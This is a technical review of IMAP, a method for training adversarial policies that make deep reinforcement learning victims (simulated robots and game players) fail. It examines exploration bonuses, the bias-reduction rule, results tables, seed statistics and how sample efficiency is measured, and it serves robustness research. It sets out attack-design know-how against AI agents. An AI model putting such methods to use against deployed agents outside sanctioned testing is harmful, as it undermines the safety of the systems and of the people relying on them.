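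The drawback is that the bonus depends on what the network currently retains and how fast it learns. In the two-chain puzzle, PPO with an RND bonus found the larger reward in 40% to 55% of runs on chains of length 5 to 15, while PPO alone never found it. In the other runs, PPO with RND typically explored one chain to the end, settled on the reward there and forgot to explore the other. PC-PG succeeded in every run. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar problem in the CIM experiments, where RND failed even on a two-dimensional map and a pendulum, and ICM rarely succeeded on either. IMAP uses nearest neighbours to avoid this kind of forgetting, since a stored state stays in the history whatever the network learns later. The PC-PG result supports a long memory in general, but PC-PG also stores how to return to old states, which may have contributed to its success.

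The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) trains a network to predict the next state, which depends on what the victim does. A network that predicts it well has therefore learned something about the victim's policy, which gives the attacker part of a surrogate model. An intrinsic reward based on distances between visited states does not require predicting the victim's behavior.

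## Balancing exploration against attack, and the measured gains

An exploration bonus that helps an attacker find a weakness can later hinder the attack, because the attacker may get more reward from continuing to explore than from making the victim fail more often.

### How a bonus can weaken an attack

Suppose an attacker chooses between two policies. The first makes the victim fail in 90% of episodes, usually by knocking it over early, and collects an average exploration bonus of 0.2 per episode. The second, which drives the victim around the map, makes it fail in only 50% of episodes but collects a bonus of 0.8. IMAP subtracts 1 whenever the victim succeeds, so with an exploration weight of 1 the first policy scores −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1 and the second scores −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3. The attacker will prefer the weaker attack whenever the weight is above two-thirds.

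The same problem occurs in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong et al., 2022) illustrates it with an agent whose task rewards are all at the top of a map. Every location is new at the start of training, so the agent can increase its total reward by walking along the bottom corridor, away from the task rewards. In Atari games, an RND bonus helped PPO greatly in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, but made it worse in James Bond.

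Researchers usually deal with this by trying many weights and keeping the best. But the best weight differs between tasks and can change during training, and each trial requires the attacker to play another full round against the victim. Saving the adversary after each update and using the most successful copy requires less play. This helps if the adversary gets worse late in training, but not if the bonus led it away from the victim's weakness before it could find it.

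### Deriving the weight

Zheng and colleagues added a method to IMAP that adjusts the weight automatically, which they call bias reduction. Ideally, the attacker's final policy would also be the best possible policy for the attack objective $J_{\text{AP}}$ alone. The attacker cannot check this during training because it does not know the best achievable value. Zheng and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, which is that each new policy must attack at least as well as the previous policy $\pi_k$:

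$$\max_\pi\ J_{\text{AP}}(\pi) + J_I(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{AP}}(\pi) \geq J_{\text{AP}}(\pi_k).$$

The Lagrangian method moves the condition into the objective. It multiplies the new policy's improvement by a number $\lambda \geq 0$ and adds the result:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_{\text{AP}}(\pi) + J_I(\pi) + \lambda\left[J_{\text{AP}}(\pi) - J_{\text{AP}}(\pi_k)\right] = (1+\lambda)J_{\text{AP}}(\pi) + J_I(\pi) - \lambda J_{\text{AP}}(\pi_k).$$

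The last term does not depend on the new policy, so it has no effect on which policy is best. Dividing the rest by $1+\lambda$ has no effect on the choice either. The attacker can therefore maximise

$$J_{\text{AP}}(\pi) + \tau_k J_I(\pi), \qquad \tau_k = \frac{1}{1+\lambda_k}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ means a smaller weight on exploration. To find the right $\lambda$, the method looks for the value that minimises $\mathcal{L}$ while the policy maximises it. The slope of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $\lambda$ is the expression in square brackets, so a gradient step of size $\eta$ gives

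$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\ \lambda_k - \eta\left[J_{\text{AP}}(\pi_{k+1}) - J_{\text{AP}}(\pi_k)\right]\right).$$

Zheng and colleagues omit the lower limit of 0 from the printed rule, but their derivation requires it. Without the limit, $\lambda$ could reach −1, and the formula for the weight would divide by zero.

IMAP starts with $\lambda = 0$, so the initial weight is 1. It trains separate value networks for the success signal and the bonus, calculates an advantage from each, and gives PPO the success advantage plus $\tau_k$ times the bonus advantage. Since $J_{\text{AP}}$ is the attack success rate minus 1, the expression in brackets is the change in the success rate.

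### Three updates

Suppose the step size is 5 and the attack initially succeeds in 10% of episodes.

| Update | Attack success rate | Change | New $\lambda$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% → 30% | +0.20 | 0 − 5 × 0.20 = −1, raised to 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 30% → 10% | −0.20 | 0 + 5 × 0.20 = 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 10% → 20% | +0.10 | 1 − 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 | 0.67 |

The first update improves the attack, so $\lambda$ would fall if it were not already at its lower limit. The second makes the attack worse and halves the weight on exploration. The third reverses half of the attack's decline, and the weight rises again.

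### Whether the weight falls during training

Zheng and colleagues describe bias reduction as a gradual shift in which the attacker concentrates on exploring at first, then turns to exploiting the weaknesses it has found as $\lambda$ grows during training. Under the update rule, however, $\lambda$ rises only when a new policy attacks less well than the one before it, so an attacker that improves at every update keeps exploring at full weight until training ends.

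Adding up the updates gives a simpler form of the rule. If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and cannot go below it, then

$$\lambda_k = \eta\left[\max_{j \leq k} J_{\text{AP}}(\pi_j) - J_{\text{AP}}(\pi_k)\right],$$

which is the step size times the gap between the best success rate so far and the current one. After the third update above, the gap is 30% − 20%, and 5 × 0.10 = 0.5. The rule cuts exploration after a setback and restores it once the attack is back at its best. This is reasonable protection for a good attack, but it isn't a schedule for moving from exploration to exploitation.

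Measurement noise could still make $\lambda$ grow. If the true success rate stays at 50% and the attacker measures it over 25 episodes per round, each measurement has a standard error of 10 percentage points, and after a few hundred rounds the best one will be around 80% by luck. A typical measurement is then about 30 points below the best, which with a step size of 5 reduces the weight to 0.4. So the weight may well have fallen in the experiments even while the attack was neither improving nor getting worse.

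More seriously, the rule does not respond to an attack that is stable but poor. If the attacker in the first example settles on the policy that succeeds half the time, its success rate stops changing and $\lambda$ stays at 0, so nothing pushes the attacker towards the policy that succeeds 90% of the time.

EIPO (Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization), by Chen and colleagues, handles this case better. It also increases the weight on the task reward through a multiplier, but it compares the exploring policy with a second policy that learns from the task reward alone. If the second policy reached 90% while the exploring policy stayed at 50%, the multiplier would keep rising until the exploring policy caught up. In both Montezuma's Revenge and James Bond, EIPO matched the better of PPO with the bonus and PPO without it.

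EIPO requires a second policy network and a rule for when to train each policy. Switching at every iteration hurt performance, so Chen and colleagues switched only when the objective stopped improving. They reduced the data needed by using one policy's play to estimate the other's return, which works only while the two policies are similar. A black-box attacker could use EIPO without learning anything more about the victim. However, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) points out, EIPO does not guarantee that the best policies stay the same after the bonus is added.

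IMAP has no such guarantee either. Zheng and colleagues state that their condition makes the attack objective increase monotonically, but the algorithm only penalises a fall after it has happened. A steady increase would not be enough anyway, because an attack that goes from 10% to 15%, 17.5%, 18.75% and so on keeps improving but never passes 20%.

### Results on nine sparse-reward tasks

Zheng and colleagues compared IMAP with SA-RL on nine tasks in which the victim is rewarded only for finishing. In six, a simulated robot has to move forward or stand up. In two, an Ant has to find its way through a map, and in FetchReach, a robot arm has to reach a target position. Both methods learned from the success signal. The table gives the victim's average score over 1,000 episodes, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. A victim that always fails scores about 0 or slightly less.

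| Task | No attack | SA-RL | State coverage | Policy coverage | Risk | Divergence | Best with bias reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseHopper | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| SparseWalker2d | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| SparseHalfCheetah | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| SparseAnt | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
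| SparseHumanoidStandup | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| SparseHumanoid | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| AntUMaze | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Ant4Rooms | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| FetchReach | 0.99 | 0.31 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.73 | 0.51 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

Random noise of the same size only lowered the average to 0.96, so all five attacks had learned something. Policy coverage was the best single method on average. It beat SA-RL on five tasks and lost on four, but its wins were mostly larger, especially on SparseHumanoidStandup, where SA-RL barely affected the victim. State coverage beat SA-RL on seven tasks, though four of those wins were by 0.03 or less. Divergence did no better than SA-RL on average, and risk did worse.

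With 1,000 episodes, the standard error of a score is at most about 0.02, so most of the larger gaps are not due to chance in the evaluation. They could still be due to chance in training, because the spread that Zheng and colleagues report is between episodes and does not show how much the result would vary if they trained the same attack again.

It is also unclear which formula produced the policy-coverage scores. An earlier version of the paper, *IMAP* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023), defines policy coverage as the sum of $\sqrt{d_\pi(s)/\rho(s)}$ over all states, whereas the later version uses the entropy of $\rho$. These formulas lead to different bonuses, yet both versions report the same policy-coverage scores on SparseHopper and SparseWalker2d.

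### The effect of bias reduction

Bias reduction made the best available attack worse on average. Choosing the best of the four original attacks on each task gives an average of 0.11, while choosing the best of the four bias-reduced attacks gives the 0.21 in the last column. The 0.21 is not directly comparable with the 0.28 for policy coverage, which comes from using a single method on every task.

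Most of this difference comes from SparseWalker2d, where the best score went from −0.04 to 0.80. Without that task, the two averages are 0.13 and 0.14. Bias reduction improved the best score on four tasks, but by only 0.02 on three of them. It left one score unchanged and worsened the other four.

Bias reduction helped some attacks that the exploration bonus had interfered with. In Ant4Rooms it lowered the victim's score under the risk attack from 0.74 to 0.22, and in AntUMaze it lowered the score under the policy coverage attack from 0.37 to 0.19. On SparseWalker2d, the earlier version of the paper shows the opposite effect, with the victim's score rising from 0.66 to 0.91 under state coverage and from 0.63 to 0.84 under policy coverage.

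The update rule may explain the failure on SparseWalker2d, where the victim rarely fails by chance. Suppose the attack succeeds in 10% of episodes in one lucky round and in none in the next. With a step size of 50, the largest that Zheng and colleagues recommend, $\lambda$ rises to 5 and the weight on exploration drops to 0.17. The weight recovers only when the success rate does, which may itself require exploration.

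Zheng and colleagues tested step sizes of 1, 5, 10 and 50 with policy coverage and found that step size made little difference, although larger steps did somewhat better. Larger steps also turn the bonus off sooner when measurements are noisy, so the attacker may not have needed much exploration after the early rounds on these tasks.

### Where the risk term works

The risk term, which by default rewards the attacker for keeping the victim near its starting state, had the most uneven results of the four. On SparseWalker2d it almost entirely stopped the victim from succeeding, while every other attack left the victim with a score of at least 0.63. In AntUMaze the victim still scored 0.97 against the risk term.

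Zheng and colleagues attribute the success to the robot's instability. The results on the sparse tasks fit this explanation, since the risk attack beat SA-RL only on the Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, which all have to stay upright as they move. A four-legged Ant is much harder to knock over, so the attacker has to keep it from its goal for the whole episode.

The shape of the maze probably made this harder. In AntUMaze the victim walks around a U-shaped corridor whose ends are fairly close together in a straight line. After the bend, walking towards the goal also brings the victim closer to its starting point. For the last part of the route, the bonus therefore rewards the attacker for letting the victim succeed.

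The choice of target state does not explain every failure. In SparseHumanoidStandup the robot starts on the ground and has to get up, so the attacker should keep it near its starting state. The victim still scored 0.99 under the risk attack. Policy coverage lowered that score to 0.23, so the victim did have a weakness. The humanoid's state has 378 numbers, so the height of its torso may count for too little in the total distance.

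Instability isn't a reliable guide to the best term either. On the ordinary version of Walker2d, which rewards the victim at every step, the risk attack was the weakest of the five. It lowered the victim's reward from 4,472 to 2,966, about as much as random noise did. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the best term depends closely on the type of task, but the same two-legged robot had very different weaknesses under two training rewards. A tester who knew only the victim's body shape could not have chosen the right term in advance.

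### Undefended victims with dense rewards

In the tasks that reward the victim at every step, Zheng and colleagues attacked the same four undefended robots that Zhang and colleagues used to test the original SA-RL. The attackers again learned only from the success signal. The table gives the victim's average reward over 300 episodes.

| Victim | No attack | SA-RL | State coverage | Policy coverage | Risk | Divergence |
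|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Walker2d | 4472 | 1253 | 1002 | 895 | 2966 | 947 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Ant | 5687 | 351 | 310 | 212 | 188 | 284 |

These victims are so fragile that the exploration method makes little practical difference. SA-RL already removed 97% of the Hopper's reward and 94% of the Ant's. On Walker2d, three of the four IMAP attacks clearly beat SA-RL, by 251 to 358 points, but SA-RL had already removed more than 3,200.

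The results also show that a success signal can be enough for a strong attack. SA-RL left the Hopper with a reward of 80 here, compared with 636 in the original experiment, where the attacker received the victim's training reward. The HalfCheetah and the Ant scored higher here than in the original, with 0 and 351 compared with −660 and −872. The HalfCheetah scored exactly 0 in every episode under four attacks, which suggests that Zheng and colleagues' scoring does not go below zero. If so, the table cannot show differences between attacks that made it run backwards.

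### The count of 15 wins in 22

Zheng and colleagues also attacked 18 robots that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. Across all 22 victims, they report that IMAP beat SA-RL on 15 and was comparable on the other seven. By average reward, IMAP tied SA-RL on three of those seven and narrowly lost on four.

The count compares the best of four IMAP attacks with a single SA-RL attack, which gives IMAP a large advantage even if its method is no better. If all five attacks were equally good and differed only by luck, the best of the four would beat the fifth in 80% of comparisons. IMAP won 15 of the 19 comparisons that were not ties, or 79%, which is about what one would expect if the bonuses had no effect.

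On its own, policy coverage, the method Zheng and colleagues recommend trying first, had 13 wins, 2 ties and 7 losses. If the two methods compared were equally good, policy coverage would have about a 13% chance of winning at least 13 of the 20 decided cases. The margins favour it more than the count does. It lost by between 1 and 70 points, but nine of its wins were by more than 100 points, one of them by 855. The margin was more than twice the standard error from 300 episodes in ten of the wins and only one of the losses.

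The gains were concentrated on two robots. The victims' average reward was 12% lower under policy coverage than under SA-RL for each of the Hopper and Walker2d, but less than 2% lower for the HalfCheetah and the Ant. The risk attack was worse than SA-RL on average for all four robots. These results support policy coverage as a moderately better default than random noise, although Zheng and colleagues chose it after seeing the results for all four terms.

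A fair baseline for the best of four IMAP attacks would be the best of four SA-RL attacks with different random seeds. Otherwise the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of different bonuses from the benefit of more attempts.

### Results in the two-player games

In the games between simulated robots, Zheng and colleagues found that policy coverage plus bias reduction succeeded more often than AP-MARL. The attack success rate rose from 59.64% with AP-MARL to 83.91% in You Shall Not Pass, and from 47.02% to 56.96% in Kick and Defend.

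The attacker also behaved differently. In You Shall Not Pass, AP-MARL learned to collapse and lie still, which failed to stop the runner in the example shown, while IMAP learned to move into the runner's path and make it fall. This looks more like ordinary good play than the confusion that Gleave and colleagues found, where the runner fell without being touched. Blindfolding the runner, as Gleave and colleagues did, would help show how much of IMAP's success still depends on what the runner sees.

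Zheng and colleagues call 83.91% a state-of-the-art result, but Gleave and colleagues reported 86% for AP-MARL alone, while Jiang and colleagues reported 51%. Those two AP-MARL results differ by 35 points, more than the 24-point gain from IMAP, so the gain is convincing only if it holds up over several training runs of both methods.

The figures for Kick and Defend differ even more. Even the stronger attack here beat the victim in only 57% of games, far below the 93% that Gleave and colleagues reported and also below the 80% that their ordinary opponent achieved. The papers may not have attacked the same kicker, but this victim could still have much larger weaknesses that neither method found.

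### Which robot's states matter

In a two-player game, IMAP weights coverage of the victim's states by $\xi$ and coverage of the attacker's own states by $1-\xi$. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on You Shall Not Pass, the attack worked well at $\xi = 0.5$ and $\xi = 1$, but at $\xi = 0$ its success rate fell to about 60%, the same as AP-MARL's.

At $\xi = 0$, only the attacker's own states earn a bonus, and the result suggests that exploring them does not help here. The attack still works at $\xi = 1$, where only the victim's states earn a bonus. The useful part of the bonus must therefore be the reward for bringing the victim into unfamiliar states.

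Zheng and colleagues conclude the opposite, that coverage of the attacker's states is critical. This cannot be true if their formula is right, because the formula gives that coverage no weight at $\xi = 1$. They may have written the symbol for the attacker where they meant the victim, or their code may swap the two weights. If the code swaps them, the practical advice is reversed, and the attacker needs to explore its own behaviour.

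The formula's version is more plausible, because an intrinsic bonus is supposed to lead the attacker to the victim's failures, and coverage of the attacker's own states does not measure those. Bias reduction was on throughout the ablation, yet the attack did no better than AP-MARL at $\xi = 0$, so bias reduction cannot have produced the 24-point gain without a useful bonus.

### Work since IMAP

Zheng and colleagues presented the work at the peer-reviewed DSN conference in June 2024 and released their code. As of late 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication.

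*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* addresses the same lack of feedback differently. Its basic reward also depends only on whether the victim completes its mission, so the attacker does not need the victim's reward function. The attacker receives nothing if the victim succeeds and a large reward at the last step if the victim fails.

Its rule-based variant adds rewards during the episode for progress along particular paths to failure, and its main method trains a model to estimate the attacker's reward. Such rewards give the attacker more information than a novelty bonus does, because they distinguish new states that bring the victim closer to failure from states that are merely new. But someone has to define the paths to failure first, so the attacker may miss weaknesses that nobody thought of, which IMAP's exploration is meant to find.

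## How sample efficiency is measured

An attack is sample-efficient if it makes the victim fail after little interaction. Zheng and colleagues claim sample efficiency as one of IMAP's main advantages over SA-RL and AP-MARL. Papers on adversarial policies measure it in four ways, and the same attack can look efficient by one measure but not by another.

| Measure | Example | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
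| Steps to reach a given attack strength | IMAP's risk attack stops the victim on SparseWalker2d within 0.5 million steps | The choice of threshold, and runs that never reach it |
| Attack strength at a fixed budget | After 5 million steps, the same victim still scores 0.85 under SA-RL | How quickly the attack improved, and whether more training would change the order |
| Attacker's steps as a share of the victim's training | AP-MARL uses less than 3% | How long the victim happened to train, and the attacker's tuning and discarded runs |
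| Wall-clock time | AP-MARL takes about 8 hours on 4 processor cores | The hardware and the speed of the simulator |

Which method looks better can depend on the threshold. On Zheng and colleagues' nine sparse-reward tasks, the victim's score at the end of training was below 0.5 on seven tasks with SA-RL and eight with policy coverage. It was below 0.25 on two tasks with SA-RL and four with policy coverage, and below 0.15 on two tasks with each method.

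Runs that never reach the threshold have to count too, or a method that succeeds rarely but quickly will look efficient. Suppose a run succeeds with probability $p$, successful runs take $T$ steps on average, and the attacker gives up on a run after $B$ steps. If it starts again after each failure, it needs on average

$$T + \frac{1-p}{p}\,B$$

steps to get one working adversary. A method that succeeds within 1 million steps in a quarter of its runs, and wastes 5 million in the rest, costs 1 + 3 × 5 = 16 million steps. A method that always succeeds after 4 million is four times cheaper.

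Wall-clock time includes computation that step counts leave out. For example, IMAP's policy-coverage bonus depends on each new state's nearest neighbours among all earlier states. Comparing every state with every earlier one would take about 12.5 trillion distance calculations over 5 million steps. Faster search methods can reduce this number, but SA-RL doesn't need to calculate these distances.

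### The attacker's share of the victim's training

The 20 million steps that Gleave and colleagues used for each adversary were between 1.5% and 2.9% of the victim's training.

Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries against each victim, for 20 million steps each, and kept the best. This took 100 million steps per victim, or 7% to 15% of the number used to train the victim itself. They had also tuned five of PPO's settings, including the learning rate and batch size, with a random search of 100 samples. If every trial had lasted 20 million steps, the search would have used 2 billion steps, more than any victim's training. The real figure may be much lower, because trials in a search are often shorter than final runs.

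The next attacker doesn't have to repeat all of this work. The search used only Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans, but the settings it found also produced the 86% win rate in You Shall Not Pass, and anyone can now copy them from the paper. The training runs for the five seeds can't be reused in this way, because an attacker has to train new adversaries for every new victim.

An attack's steps as a share of the victim's training steps also depend on how long the victim trained. Zhang and colleagues trained their undefended Hopper for 2 million steps and their Ant for 10 million. Zheng and colleagues allowed 5 million steps per attack in their sparse-reward tasks. An attack of that length on the Hopper would equal 250% of the victim's training steps, though it would still use only a quarter of the steps that AP-MARL does.

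The budgets behind published results vary widely.

| Attack | Steps in one training run | Runs behind the reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-MARL, original | 20 million | Best of 5 seeds, after the search over settings |
| SA-RL, original | No figure in the paper | Lowest of 100 to 200 adversaries |
| IMAP and the SA-RL rerun, sparse tasks | 5 million | No number of seeds in the text |
| Misalign attack on teams | 5,000 recorded steps | One set of recordings, with no practice attacks |

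Lee and colleagues also used 5 million steps for their attack on motor commands, and the image tests in *SEBA* gave SA-RL 4 million.

### What the tenfold claim leaves out

Zheng and colleagues illustrate IMAP's efficiency with two tasks. On SparseWalker2d, the risk attack lowered the victim's score from 0.95 to −0.04 within 0.5 million steps, a tenth of the 5-million-step budget. On SparseHumanoidStandup, the policy coverage attack lowered the score to 0.4 within 2.5 million steps, while SA-RL used all 5 million to lower it from 0.99 to 0.88.

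Both comparisons use the full budget of 5 million steps as SA-RL's step count, because SA-RL never matched IMAP's result. SA-RL might have needed far more steps, so the true ratios could be larger than ten and two. But these are the two tasks on which SA-RL did worst. On SparseHopper and SparseAnt, SA-RL ended with a stronger attack than policy coverage did.

The tenfold figure also holds only if the attacker already knows to use the risk term. The other three terms worked poorly on SparseWalker2d even with the full budget. An attacker that has to find the right term also uses samples testing the wrong ones.

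| How the attacker searches | Total steps | Compared with one SA-RL run of 5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the risk term | 0.5 million | 10 times fewer |
| Trains all four side by side and stops when one works | 2 million | 2.5 times fewer |
| Tries them one after another in random order | 8 million on average | 1.6 times more |
| Tries policy coverage first, then the rest in random order | 10.5 million on average | 2.1 times more |
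| Trains all four for the full budget | 20 million | 4 times more |

Training the four side by side is the best plan and keeps some of the saving, although one of four SA-RL runs with different seeds might also have succeeded. Zheng and colleagues advise trying policy coverage first, which on this task would have taken the attacker 5 million steps before it moved on.

Adding bias reduction to each term gives eight attacks, which take 40 million steps in total. Zheng and colleagues seem to be referring to this when they write that an attacker need not collect eight times as many samples unless it wants the best possible performance.

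The claim for SparseHumanoidStandup is safer because it uses the term they recommend trying first, though they recommended it in hindsight.

### Why the baselines differ between papers

An attack's score can change greatly when another group reruns it. The table compares the original results with those of Zheng and colleagues.

| Attack and victim | Original | Rerun by Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
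| AP-MARL, win rate in You Shall Not Pass | 86% | 59.64% |
| SA-RL, reward of undefended Hopper | 636 | 80 |
| SA-RL, reward of undefended Walker2d | 1086 | 1253 |
| SA-RL, reward of undefended HalfCheetah | −660 | 0 |
| SA-RL, reward of undefended Ant | −872 | 351 |

For AP-MARL, part of the gap probably comes from selection, since the 86% is the result for the best of five adversaries. If results are normally distributed, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so selection alone would explain the 26-point gap only if the standard deviation between seeds were about 23 points. That is possible if some runs learn the exploit and others never do. Differences in training length, PPO settings or code could also contribute. The reward is a less likely cause, because both groups' attackers learned only from who won.

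Besides IMAP's own margin, the choice of baseline affects whether a surrogate model seems to help. Zheng and colleagues argue that training one adds little, because Wu and colleagues' method, which uses a surrogate, reached 60% in its own paper, while AP-MARL, which does not, reached 59% in Zheng and colleagues' rerun. With Gleave and colleagues' figure for AP-MARL, Wu and colleagues' method would be 26 points worse. Neither comparison is reliable, because each uses numbers from two different experiments.

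The obvious explanation for the SA-RL result on the Ant is the reward, because only the original attacker was rewarded for making the Ant run backwards. The original score also comes from the strongest of many adversaries.

These two differences should have made the original attack stronger almost everywhere, but 10 of the 16 victims tested in both papers earned a lower reward in the rerun. Zhang and colleagues had trained 12 of the 16 to resist attacks. Longer training or better PPO settings may have helped the rerun, or the two groups may have scored the victims differently. The rerun appears to have set a floor of zero on each episode's score, which would hide the HalfCheetah's negative reward but cannot explain the Ant's 351.

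The scores without an attack add to the doubt about whether the two papers score victims the same way. For each of the 16 victims, the papers report the same average reward and standard deviation, to the last digit, although Zhang and colleagues averaged over 50 episodes and Zheng and colleagues' table gives 300. New simulations would almost never match so exactly, so Zheng and colleagues apparently took these numbers from the earlier paper. If so, their percentages for how much IMAP lowers a victim's reward compare an attack in their own setup with normal play in someone else's. Running the victims again without an attack would have shown whether the two setups give the same behaviour the same score.

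Both groups released their code, so someone could test this by running SA-RL in a single setup with each reward, training the same number of adversaries each time. Any remaining difference would come from the reward.

### When picking the best seed is fair

Zheng and colleagues argue that large variance matters little in practice because an attacker needs only one adversary that works. The attacker can train several, try each against the frozen victim and use the best one. A developer testing its own agent can do the same.

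Comparing methods has a different purpose, which is to predict which one will do better the next time someone uses it. The best result is a poor guide because it rises with the number of runs. Suppose two methods both win 60% of games on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds. The best of 5 runs will win about 72% on average, and the best of 100 about 85%, so the method with more runs will look better even though the two are equal.

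The winner's score is also likely to be too high, because luck in the evaluation helps decide which run wins. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to evolve reinforcement learning algorithms, chose the best of many candidate programs and then tested the winners again. Their scores fell on seven of nine tasks and rose on two. The falls were small, at most 0.071 on the paper's fitness scale, but an attacker working in a simulator can easily avoid reporting an inflated score by retesting the winner.

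Zhang and colleagues trained 21 victims with each method. They picked the strongest SA-RL adversary for each victim but reported the victim with median robustness, so their results estimate how badly a typical victim can fail.

A comparison of best runs can be fair if every method gets the same number of runs and the same total steps. If researchers have $n$ results sorted from weakest to strongest, $x_{(1)}, \ldots, x_{(n)}$, the expected best of $k$ runs is

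$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, x_{(i)}.$$

Each fraction is the chance that result $i$ is the strongest of $k$ randomly chosen results. With win rates of 50%, 60%, 70% and 90%, the expected best of two is about 78%, compared with a mean of 67.5%. This formula uses every run, so one lucky run affects it less.

### Intervals over seeds

The spreads that Zheng and colleagues report, such as 0.63 ± 0.45 for policy coverage on SparseWalker2d, measure variation between episodes but not between training runs.

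The uncertainty in a method's average score has two parts. With $n$ training runs and $m$ test episodes for each, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{nm}}.$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". Suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 between seeds and 0.5 between episodes. Testing one adversary for 1,000 episodes gives a standard error of 0.10, almost all of it from the choice of seed, so more episodes would barely reduce it. Testing ten adversaries with different seeds for 100 episodes each gives a standard error of 0.035.

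*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports 95% confidence intervals and a robust average, but computes them over 50 episodes instead of repeated training runs. These statistics therefore leave out how much the results would vary if the attack were trained again on new recordings.

Even across seeds, a plus-or-minus figure needs a label. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) explains that a standard deviation measures the spread between runs, while a confidence interval measures the uncertainty in their mean. The usual 95% interval is

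$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1,\,0.975}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $t$ is a factor that grows when there are few of them. The interval extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean with 3 seeds, 1.2 with 5, 0.7 with 10 and 0.5 with 20. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, found a similar pattern when they measured intervals on their benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. The intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so they used ten.

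The number of seeds a comparison needs depends on the size of the gain. To detect a difference $\Delta$ between two methods, each method needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds. With a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the squared bracket is about 7.85. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, measured a standard deviation of 0.05 between its own runs. At that level, a 5-point gain needs 16 seeds for each method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain about 99.

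Larger gains take fewer seeds to detect. If the standard deviation between seeds is 20 points, IMAP's 24-point gain over AP-MARL in You Shall Not Pass would need 11 seeds per method, while the 10-point gain in Kick and Defend would need 64. These figures are rough because the sample-size formula is less accurate with few seeds and nobody has published the spread between seeds for IMAP.

Some researchers think even these seed counts are too low. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran eight algorithms on 14 standard tasks about 334,000 times each, then drew smaller samples to see what a normal experiment would have found. They used bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the observed results. For some ways of averaging across tasks, these intervals missed the true value too often with fewer than 50 or 100 seeds. The researchers recommend at least 100 seeds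 for each algorithm and task.

Following this advice for SA-RL and IMAP's four terms on the nine sparse tasks would take 4,500 runs and 22.5 billion steps, or about a year on four cores at the speed Gleave and colleagues reported. A research group with a cluster could do it, but few would use that much computing time for one table. Jordan and colleagues therefore suggest relying less on rankings and more on controlled experiments that explain how a method works. Blindfolding the runner in You Shall Not Pass is a good example, because the change from 14% to 99% is large enough to interpret without a hundred seeds.

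When a study compares many methods on many tasks, some differences will look significant by chance, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for the number of comparisons. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that comparing point estimates from five runs per game on an Atari benchmark gave false positives more than half the time. They proposed the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarter of runs before averaging.

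The interquartile mean is less suitable for evaluating attacks than for evaluating ordinary agents. It estimates typical performance reliably but discards the strongest runs, which an attacker would keep. Jordan and colleagues raise the opposite concern about ordinary algorithms, that the discarded failures matter to anyone who needs a method to work every time.

An average can also be a score that no run gets. In the MountainCar task, each run of one algorithm in *RLDISCOVER* either reached the goal, with a score of about −130, or failed with −200. The average was −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten. Reporting that eight of the ten runs succeeded is more informative. Attacks that learn from the success signal may have similarly split results if the victim never fails in some runs.

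*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports the chance that a new seed will succeed, with a Wilson interval, which works even when all runs succeed or all fail. With 50 successes in 50 runs, the interval is 92.9% to 100%. Attack papers rarely include that many runs. If five attacks on a victim all fail, the 95% interval for the next attack's chance of success still reaches 43%, so five failures don't show that the victim is safe.

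### When samples are the real constraint

If an attacker has a simulator and a copy of the victim, collecting samples mostly takes computing time. Tomilin and colleagues trained every agent for 500 million steps, 25 times as many as AP-MARL used, and ran the simulation on a graphics processor to make training up to 200 times faster than on comparable older benchmarks. Needing a tenth as many samples would cut AP-MARL's run from 8 hours to 48 minutes, which is convenient but hardly changes what an attacker can do.

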